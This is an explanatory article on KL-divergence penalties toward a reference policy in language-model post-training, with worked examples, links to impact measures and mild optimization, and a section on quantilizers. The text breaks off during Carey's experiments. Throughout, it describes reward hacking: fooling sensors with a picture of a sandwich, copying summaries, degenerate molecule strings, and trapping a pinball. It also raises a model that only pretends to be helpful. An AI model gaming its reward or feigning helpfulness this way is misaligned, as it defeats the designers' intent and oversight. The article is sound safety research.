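# Penalizing departure from a reference policy as a limit on AI impact and optimization

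## Background: pursuing a flawed objective while staying near a known policy

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself. Developers add it because the score they train the model on only approximates what they want, and a model optimized for such a score without constraint tends to behave in ways they did not intend. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty interests AI safety researchers because it resembles two limits they had already called for in the abstract, one on a system's effects on the world beyond its task and one on how far it optimizes its objective.

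### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model continues documents, which limits its usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers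 the same prompt in two sentences.

That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is again next-token prediction, but on questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a reply, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one can also treat the reply as a single action. The *reference policy* is the fixed policy from which the training objective penalizes departures, typically the model before reinforcement learning began.

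In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled four continuations of a text from a version of GPT-2, asked a paid labeler to pick the best, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. They then trained the policy using the reward model's output as the score. 5,000 of these comparisons were enough to make the text more positive or more vividly descriptive.

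The reward model produces a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* would be the score that captures what the designers want, but nobody can compute it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason for using a reward model. The two rewards can differ as early as the labeling stage. On comparisons where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to summaries that people had written, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The proxy reward had gone up, but it is doubtful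 that the summaries were better in the sense anyone intended.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward below what the reference policy achieves. The copying summarizer may not qualify, since the untuned model's summaries could well have been worse. A clearer case comes from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system is supposed to put food in a room, and its training signal comes from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. It could get full reward without delivering any food by showing the camera a printed picture of a sandwich, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and fooling the person. The agenda adds that greater capability makes this problem worse, because a better optimizer is better at finding loopholes.

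### Measuring departure from the reference

The KL divergence of a new policy from the reference is the average, over the new policy's own choices, of the logarithm of how much likelier each choice has become:

KL(new ‖ reference) = sum over choices of new(choice) × ln[ new(choice) / reference(choice) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Making a choice e times (about 2.7 times) as likely adds one nat to the penalty each time the policy makes that choice.

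Suppose the reference policy answers a certain prompt in English 99% of the time and in French 1% of the time, and training moves it to an even split. A French reply has become 50 times likelier, and ln 50 is 3.91. An English reply is now about half as likely as before, which contributes −0.68. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1.61 nats. Averaging over the reference policy's choices instead, and asking how much likelier each is under the reference than under the new policy, gives 0.64. The order of the two policies matters, and at the extremes it matters enormously:

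| New policy (English / French) | KL(new ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.01 | infinite |
| 0% / 100% | 4.61 | infinite |

In the third row, a policy that gives up French altogether has a KL divergence of a hundredth of a nat from the reference policy. The figure is small because the divergence averages only over choices the new policy makes, and it never chooses French. Measured in the other direction, the divergence is infinite. People who train models still speak of "KL distance", though Lambert notes that the quantity fails the formal requirements for a distance.

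The penalty in language-model training is the reverse KL divergence, which takes the new policy as its first argument. It is convenient to estimate by sampling from the model in training and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled tokens. The penalty is large when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely did, but small when it stops doing something the reference policy rarely did. If the reference policy adds a warning to one reply in a hundred, training can remove the warning with almost no penalty.

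### The penalized objective

With these pieces the objective is short. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected proxy reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where β is the price of a nat in units of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue the proxy. In practice Ziegler and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, subtracted β times the log of the probability ratio from the reward of each sampled reply, which averages out to the same thing.

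One can also fix the distance and let the penalty coefficient β vary. A hard cap on total nats is a *KL budget*, and the 2019 experiments used something close to it. Runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended up at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. Some experiments therefore set a target distance and used a controller that raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy was closer than the target. One set of runs aimed at 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. That is only a third of a nat per token, but it means that a whole continuation written by the new policy is typically about 3,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference.

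Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained on samples from the original model and could be badly wrong about text unlike them. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore supplied part of the task description that was missing from the labels and the reward. When the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward and allowed the policy to move further away, the reward rose and the text became less natural.

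### Limiting effects and limiting effort

Taylor and colleagues list eight research problems, and two of them bear directly on a penalty of this kind. They keep the two apart.

Under the heading of impact measures, they ask for a regularizer, an added term in the objective, that discourages large unintended side effects. This approach, *impact regularization*, penalizes a system for changing the world relative to a chosen baseline. In their example, a system that builds a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. They discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalize the difference between the state of the world if the system carries out its plan and the state if it follows a designated null policy. But the family living in its new house is also a difference, so the system might score better by building the house and keeping the family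 out.

*Mild optimization* means pursuing an objective only to a limited degree, with plans only as clever as the task requires. It is meant to prevent cases like a machine that is told to make 1,000 paperclips and uses every available resource to make sure the count is right. Some existing techniques roughly approximate it. Engineers stop training early to avoid overfitting, and game designers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing it. Taylor and colleagues also discuss quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the better-scoring part of a reference distribution instead of taking the single best action.

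A system can have either property without the other, and the agenda gives an example of each case. In the first, a system with an impact penalty minimizes that penalty by using every means it has to stop bystanders from noticing what it does. In the second, a system accepts the first plan it finds with a 99.9% chance of producing enough paperclips. The first plan it considers is to make as many as physically possible, so it has a vast effect on the world after only a brief search.

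The KL penalty can be described as both an impact measure and a limit on optimization. It resembles an impact measure because it treats the reference policy as the default, in place of the null policy, and penalizes departures from it. However, Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal compares states of the world, while the KL penalty compares probabilities of actions. The penalty also limits optimization by stopping the optimizer short of the maximum. The best policy under the penalized objective is the reference policy reweighted toward high-reward replies, and at any β above zero it still produces some replies that score below the best available. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to regularize against optimizing too hard because it was unclear how to measure optimization, and KL divergence from the reference policy is at least a candidate measure.

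What counts as success for the penalty depends on whether it is meant to limit impact or to make optimization milder. If it is meant to limit impact, a policy a few nats from the reference should leave the world much as the reference would have, and the reference's own effects must be harmless. If it is meant as mild optimization, large changes in the world are acceptable as long as the proxy reward remains a decent guide to the true reward across all the policies that the budget allows.

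### Fixed and moving references

Reinforcement learning uses a second kind of closeness constraint that is easy to confuse with this one, partly because the formulas can be identical. In each round of training, the current policy generates a batch of data, and the algorithm uses that batch to improve the policy, which then generates the next batch. Because the data come from the current policy, they cannot reliably guide a large change to it. The constraint therefore keeps the new policy within a trust region, the zone around the current policy where the algorithm relies on the data.

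*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, known as PPO. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the probability before the update, and it uses clipping to remove any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper also tested a KL penalty against the pre-update policy as an alternative. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behavior scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL variant 0.74, and using neither −0.39.

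After every round, the updated policy becomes the new point of comparison, so the constraint limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total. If the ratio for some action rose by the full 20% each round, an action with a probability of 0.1% would pass 10% after 26 rounds without breaking the limit in any of them. Clipping does not strictly enforce even the per-round limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping fails to bound KL divergence. Only a fixed reference can be used to measure the accumulated drift or serve as a default in the sense that matters for impact or mild optimization.

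Many training runs use both limits. The objective in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) clips against the policy that collected the data and adds a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, and the paper calls both of these policies the reference policy. Terminology is inconsistent in other papers too. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a penalty toward a "fixed reference policy" but gives the pre-update policy as the typical choice, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty toward a fixed fine-tuned model as a trust region. Lambert notes that language-model developers often take only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect and the penalty toward the fixed reference restrains the policy instead.

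That fixed reference need not be the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues used pretrained GPT-2 for summarization, but for the style tasks they first fine-tuned it on a collection of books and made its sampling less random. Lambert reports that developers now usually choose the instruction-tuned model, which comes from supervised fine-tuning, but can also use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some developers use no fixed reference. In his 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists recent recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the penalty for departing from the reference and control only the drift from the policy that generated the data.

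The choice of reference can change the outcome even when β and the reward stay the same. With pretrained Llama as the reference, a rambling response about plant breeders' rights incurs no penalty, while a two-sentence answer incurs some. An instruction-tuned reference roughly reverses this. Anyone relying on the penalty for safety therefore needs to know whether it limits the change a system makes in the world, how hard the system optimizes a flawed score, or only how unfamiliar its text looks. They also need to know what the reference policy already does, good or bad, because the new policy may go on doing it without penalty.

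## How the KL penalty prices each departure

The KL penalty came to language models from control theory, where it penalizes steering a system away from what it would do on its own. It allows every departure, but the penalty for each one depends on how much more likely the steering has made it.

### The cost of steering

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) considers a system that moves at random among a finite set of states. Without control, it follows fixed transition probabilities, called its passive dynamics. The controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, rather than choosing from a set of actions as in an ordinary decision problem. It can multiply each passive probability by any factor, as long as the results sum to one. The total cost at each state is the state's own cost plus the KL divergence of the controlled probabilities from the passive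 ones.

Todorov compares this second cost to a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the log of the factor by which it has changed that state's probability. It then pays the price of whichever state comes up, or collects money if the price is negative because it had made that state less likely. The KL divergence is the expected payment. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that the problem would be trivial without this payment, because the controller would put all the probability on the state with the lowest cost.

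Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) illustrate the trade-off with a fair coin. Suppose heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is to let heads come up 27% of the time, for a combined cost and penalty of 0.38.

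### Why text fits the theory

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control in *Sequence Tutor* to neural networks that generate sequences one token at a time. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody and kept a fixed copy as the reference policy. Then they trained another copy, whose reward was a score for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often, minus the KL divergence from the fixed copy.

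In most control problems, the controller's action only partly determines what happens next. A pilot sets the rudder, for example, but the wind also affects the plane's path. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, stress that Todorov's solution assumes an essentially unconstrained controller, an assumption that fails when nature contributes some of the randomness. The assumption holds when a language model writes text, because the next state is just the text so far plus the token the model picks. The probability of an action is therefore also the probability of the next state, so the policy and the dynamics coincide. The reference policy's token probabilities serve as the passive dynamics.

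This holds only when the model writes all of the text. If a search engine or a user supplies part of it, the model controls its own tokens but not the replies to them.

Training cut the share of the network's notes that fell in excessively repeated stretches from 63% to nearly zero. In 192 paired ratings, listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes were about as likely, under the fixed network, as random picks from the 38 available.

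A second experiment, on strings of symbols that encode molecules, went less well. While designing the reward, Jaques and colleagues found that the model could exploit it by writing the single letter N, or a long run of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically high on one chemical measure. They added penalties to the reward to fix this, but the trained model still tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%. One reason they give is that carbon was highly likely under the reference policy. The KL penalty is a poor defense against reward flaws that favor what the reference policy already writes often.

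### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, write r(y) for the proxy reward of response y, and write π and π_ref for the new policy and the reference policy. The objective is

sum over y of π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β × sum over y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

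This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference": multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale.

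*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. An intermediate step shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. Every response therefore has the same reward after subtracting the penalty for making it more likely, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

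Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy usually gives a plain answer, sometimes a better one, and one time in a hundred a response that the reward model scores too highly.

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Better answer | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Hack | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
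| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.21 |
| Expected proxy reward | | 0.32 | 0.82 | 2.07 |

At β = 1 the weights before rescaling are 0.70, 0.29 × e and 0.01 × e³, or 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Their sum, Z, is 1.69. The hack becomes 12 times as likely as before, so the penalty subtracts 2.48 from its reward of 3, leaving 0.52. The plain answer has no reward, but the penalty term adds 0.52 because that answer has become less likely.

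Suppose the designers would actually give the hack a reward of −1, and the proxy is right about the other two. The true reward is then 0.28 under the reference policy and 0.35 at β = 1, so the penalized training has helped despite the hack. At β = 0.5 the true reward is −0.28, lower than under the reference policy, which is reward hacking in the full sense. Because the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, the training signal doesn't show where between β = 1 and β = 0.5 further optimization began to do harm.

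The formula multiplies the reference probability, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Todorov's controller likewise cannot create a transition that the passive dynamics rule out. But this gives little protection with language models, which generally give every token a nonzero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small without being zero.

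If a response has nonzero probability under the reference policy, the KL penalty sets no fixed cap on its *density ratio*, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The hack's density ratio is 12 at β = 1 and 59 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 100, where the hack is certain, as β shrinks toward zero. The odds between any two responses change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β), so responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds. Between the hack and the plain answer, that factor is about 20 at β = 1, and halving β squares it to about 400.

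### Charging by the token

Since a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, the KL divergence between two policies over whole texts splits into one term per token:

KL(whole text) = expected sum over positions of KL(next token, given the text so far)

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the source of the text so far. In KL(new ‖ reference), the new policy writes that text, so the penalty compares the two policies only at points the new policy reaches.

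Training can therefore apply the penalty at every token, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes, even if the reward depends on the finished reply. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), a popular implementation computes a loss for each token's divergence and follows the gradient of each loss. If that gradient treats the preceding text as fixed, it omits the effect of earlier tokens on later text and therefore on later penalties.

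Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, departures can also be very uneven. Suppose the reference policy opens a reply a certain way 1% of the time. Making that opening certain adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at the start. If the new policy then continues exactly as the reference policy would, the next thousand tokens add nothing. The same 4.6 nats spread over a thousand tokens would be a barely noticeable change in wording.

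The optimal policy chooses each token based on the rewards of the continuations that could follow it. Todorov's result, applied to text, gives the optimal probability of a token as its reference probability times a weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The weight is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's possible continuations after that token. The largest values dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference policy. After the first, every continuation earns a reward of 1. After the second, 99 continuations in 100 earn nothing and the other earns 10. If the reference policy wrote the continuation, the first token would lead to ten times as much reward on average. But at β = 1 its weight is 2.7 and the second token's is 221, so the optimal policy picks the second token 99% of the time and then almost always follows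 it with the rare continuation. If the high reward for that continuation is an error in the reward model, the optimal policy favors the tokens that lead to the error from the start.

### The reference as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. The reference policy is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) plays the role of the probability of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Since maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), training with the penalty amounts to variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too complex to compute.

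On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. In the three-response example, the reward favors the hack over the plain answer by 20 to 1 at β = 1. Halving β has the same effect as observing that evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues use the idea to explain why the penalty works. Maximizing reward alone favors a model that produces only the highest-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward were perfect. A posterior keeps the prior's spread wherever the evidence does not discriminate, which explains why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and varied. They also note that methods other than reinforcement learning work about as well when they minimize a divergence from a target distribution, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They therefore attribute the success to minimizing the divergence.

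Some people will not see collapse onto a perfect answer as a fault. Someone who wants a decision-maker rather than a model of text may want the best response every time, and can reward variety directly if it has value. Korbak and colleagues concede some of this for tasks such as translation and summarization, but answer that a model with a full distribution can provide a measure of its uncertainty, and that the single likeliest output is often a poor one. The disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. The reference policy is only a starting point if the reward is reliable, but otherwise it contains information that the reward lacks.

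The Bayesian reading also separates two ways to fail: the target distribution can be wrong, or training can miss it. Filtering, for example, can stop a model from cursing without further training. It discards each reply that contains a curse and samples again, so the remaining replies keep their relative reference probabilities. Reward with a KL penalty does not reproduce this distribution exactly. Suppose a reply earns 1 for passing some check and 0 for failing, and the reference policy passes 10% of the time. Then π* passes 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1, but no positive β raises this to 100%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the filtered reference policy to be the natural target for such rewards, and notes that the standard objective cannot directly specify it as the target.

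When a network cannot match π* exactly, training can miss the target in a systematic way, because KL(π ‖ π*) penalizes dropping good responses much less than producing bad ones. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the divergence's direction by training a small model to imitate a larger one on mathematics problems. Averaging over the student's own choices gave higher accuracy than averaging over the teacher's, but in long runs it reduced the variety of the student's tokens almost to nothing. Under further reinforcement learning, one such student fell from about 45% to 36% on a standard test, while its counterpart trained in the other direction rose from about 40% to 45%. The imitation stage used no reward, so the loss of variety came from the divergence itself. This limits how much diversity we can expect in practice from the Bayesian account. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement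 Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), however, finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the reference policy is already capable, though with some loss of training accuracy.

Korbak and colleagues note that their account also does not explain an earlier experiment's finding that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence over a training run, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β.

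### One reward, many conditions

If the posterior reading held exactly, it would be reassuring for safety, because a trained model would be the pretrained model conditioned on some observation, and one could ask what text follows from that observation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider this possibility in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A reward of 1 for a cat in the camera frame corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. For most rewards, the corresponding condition is less clear. Training for helpfulness could yield the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but equally "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "the following text is helpful". A reward for images that people find beautiful could select for a more beautiful world, or for an author who flatters the person giving the score.

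The formula has exactly one optimum, but it needs a reward for every response to every prompt, and training supplies rewards on only a sample of them. A sincere helper and a pretender can write the same replies to all the training prompts and get the same score. They differ on prompts that training never included, where their behavior depends on how the network generalizes, which the formula doesn't determine. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) has a similar structure and the same problem. It treats post-training as a choice among characters that the model learned to simulate in pretraining, and more than one character can fit the same evidence.

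Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the evidence explicit by asking people how likely a reply is to have some property and using the log of that estimate as the reward, since r/β acts as the log of a probability. Failing that, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the posterior can move from the prior.

### Price and budget

For a given reward and reference policy, varying the penalty per nat, β, produces the same set of policies as varying a KL budget. This is because the best policy within a budget is also a reward-tilted reference, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. In the three-response example, a penalty of 1 per nat corresponds to a budget of 0.30 nats, and a penalty of 0.5 to a budget of 2.21.

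The penalty and the budget give different results when the reward changes. If the proxy reward of the hack rises from 3 to 10 and β stays at 1, the optimal policy produces the hack 99% of the time, at a distance of 4.5 nats from the reference policy. A budget of 0.30 nats limits the hack's probability to about 0.16, however much the reward model overrates it.

A large reward can outweigh the KL penalty because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity under the reference policy. If every other response has a reward of zero, a response with a reference probability of 1% needs a reward of 4.6β for its probability to rise to 50%. At one in a million it needs 13.8β, and at one in a billion 20.7β. Making a bad response a thousand times rarer in the reference policy therefore raises the reward it needs by only 6.9β. A reward model can easily make errors of that size on unusual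 text, especially if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential decay.

Todorov used the same fact to find shortest paths through a network. The passive dynamics were a random walk, and every step before the destination carried a penalty. The KL penalty for a step can never exceed the log of one over the smallest probability in the passive dynamics, so Todorov could make it negligible by comparison by raising the penalty for delay far enough. The controller then takes the shortest route, almost as if there were no KL penalty. In a small test grid, a delay penalty of 50 per step was enough to recover every path length exactly after rounding.

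A budget also has weaknesses. Making an event certain takes −ln(p) nats, where p is its probability under the reference policy, so a budget of 8 nats is enough to guarantee something the reference policy does about once in 3,000 replies. Budgets also usually apply to an average over prompts. If one prompt in a thousand allows a hack, a policy that matches the reference on all the others can diverge by up to 8,000 nats on that prompt and still average 8.

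Ziegler and colleagues compromised between a fixed penalty and a fixed limit on KL divergence by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert reports that developers who still use a penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β, and gives 0.05 as the setting in one open-source training library.

A fixed β allows larger departures when rewards are scaled up, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If rewards run from 0 to R, no density ratio can exceed exp(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, that limit is about 485 million.

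## Quantilizers: capping how much likelier any action can become

A quantilizer limits the density ratio directly, so no action becomes more than a fixed number of times likelier than it was under the reference policy, however high its proxy reward. Jessica Taylor, the first author of the agenda that separated impact measures from mild optimization, proposed the design in 2015. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its objective about avoiding a crash. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so a system that picks only from actions they might plausibly take, and never makes any of those actions much likelier, keeps some of the traders' safety.

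### The algorithm

A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected proxy reward and goes down the list from the top, adding up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. The quantilizer discards everything further down and picks at random from the remaining actions, in proportion to their counted probabilities. With q = 1 this is the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference policy might take.

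In the three-response example, the reference policy gives the plain answer 70% of the time, the better answer 29% and the hack 1%. With q = 0.1, the hack ranks first and takes up 0.01 of the 0.10 available. The better answer takes the remaining 0.09, and the plain answer gets none. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.10 for the hack and 0.90 for the better answer. The table also shows other values of q, again assuming that the designers would give the hack a reward of −1.

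| q | Plain answer | Better answer | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

The true reward peaks at q = 0.3, where the quantilizer discards only the plain answer. When q is below about 0.028, the true reward is lower than under the reference policy, and at q = 0.01 the quantilizer hacks every time. So a quantilizer protects against a hack only if q is well above the hack's reference probability, which the designers may not know.

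### What the cap guarantees

The proof of the cap takes one line. An action above the cutoff has its reference probability divided by q, an action at the cutoff gets at most that, and an action below it gets zero. For every action,

quantilizer(action) ≤ reference(action) / q

Now suppose that each action has some hidden cost, which is zero or positive and which the proxy reward leaves out. Multiply both sides by the cost and add up over all actions:

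expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the reference policy) / q

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers need some confidence that the reference policy's average cost is low, but they don't need to know which actions are costly or how costly they are.

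The bound also gives a floor on the true reward. If the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by k on average under the reference policy, and is never below it for any action, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. In the example, the proxy reward for the hack is 4 too high, and the reference policy picks the hack 1% of the time, so k is 0.04. With q = 0.1, the floor is 1.20 − 0.40 = 0.80. This equals the figure in the table because the two rewards differ only for the hack, whose probability rose by the full factor of ten.

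The cap also answers an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do the task, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the reference distribution. If the reference policy does it with probability p, the quantilizer does it with probability at most p/q.

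### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal for this kind of guarantee. In the proof, an adversary sees the agent's strategy and then decides which actions carry the hidden cost, subject only to a limit on the reference policy's average cost. The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the agent's average cost is t times the reference policy's. Guaranteeing at most ten times the reference policy's average cost therefore requires that no action become more than ten times as likely as it is under that policy.

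The quantilizer collects as much proxy reward as that requirement allows. It raises the probability of the action with the highest proxy reward to its limit, then that of the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

The argument counts against agents that blend imitation and optimization but choose a single action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers agents that pick whichever action maximizes a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behavior. When the range of actions is continuous, each action has a reference probability of zero, so there is no limit on the hidden cost of choosing one with certainty. The KL-penalized optimum avoids this particular failure because it remains a distribution spread over many actions.

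A quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where hacks tend to be, even though cutting off the best 1% in the example would remove the hack altogether. Taylor's theorem assumes no knowledge of where the cost lies, so the adversary can place it anywhere, and discarding the top then only loses proxy reward. The cut makes sense for someone who knows more, for instance that the proxy's errors grow quickly toward the top of the ranking.

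### When the hidden part of the reward can be good

Carey drops the assumption, used so far, that the proxy only overrates actions. The true reward is the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and the hidden part averages at least −k over the human demonstrations that serve as the reference. The rationale is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will usually get it right when demonstrating the task.

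If the hidden part can never exceed some limit c, the quantilizer still has the best available guarantee. Its expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus

k/q + (1/q − 1) × c

With c = 0, this is Taylor's result. A positive c makes the guarantee much weaker. For k = 0.04 and q = 0.1, the amount subtracted is 0.4 if actions have no hidden benefits, and 9.4 if they can have hidden benefits of up to 1. Hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset hidden losses and make the average look harmless. A quantilizer might then discard the beneficial actions and make the harmful ones ten times as common.

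If the hidden part instead has a floor of −c but no ceiling, a maximizer guarantees the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator guarantees the demonstrations' average proxy reward minus k. Carey proves that any other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of those two figures, so one should either maximize or imitate, whichever has the higher guarantee. If the hidden part has neither floor nor ceiling, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. An adversary can make the hidden part very negative for the first action and very positive for the second, so that the two cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the strategy.

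The right assumption depends on the task. "No hidden benefits" seems reasonable for a narrow job with a clear measure of success, where the effects missing from the objective are mostly harmful. It is harder to defend for decisions with large and lasting consequences, since ordinary human choices can turn out very well or very badly for reasons that no proxy tracks. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

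### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, in each of which the agent received a proxy in place of the real objective:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line in as little time as possible. The proxy was how far to the right the car was at each moment. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, on average. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
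- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. There were 380 demonstrations.

Carey built a quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy reward.

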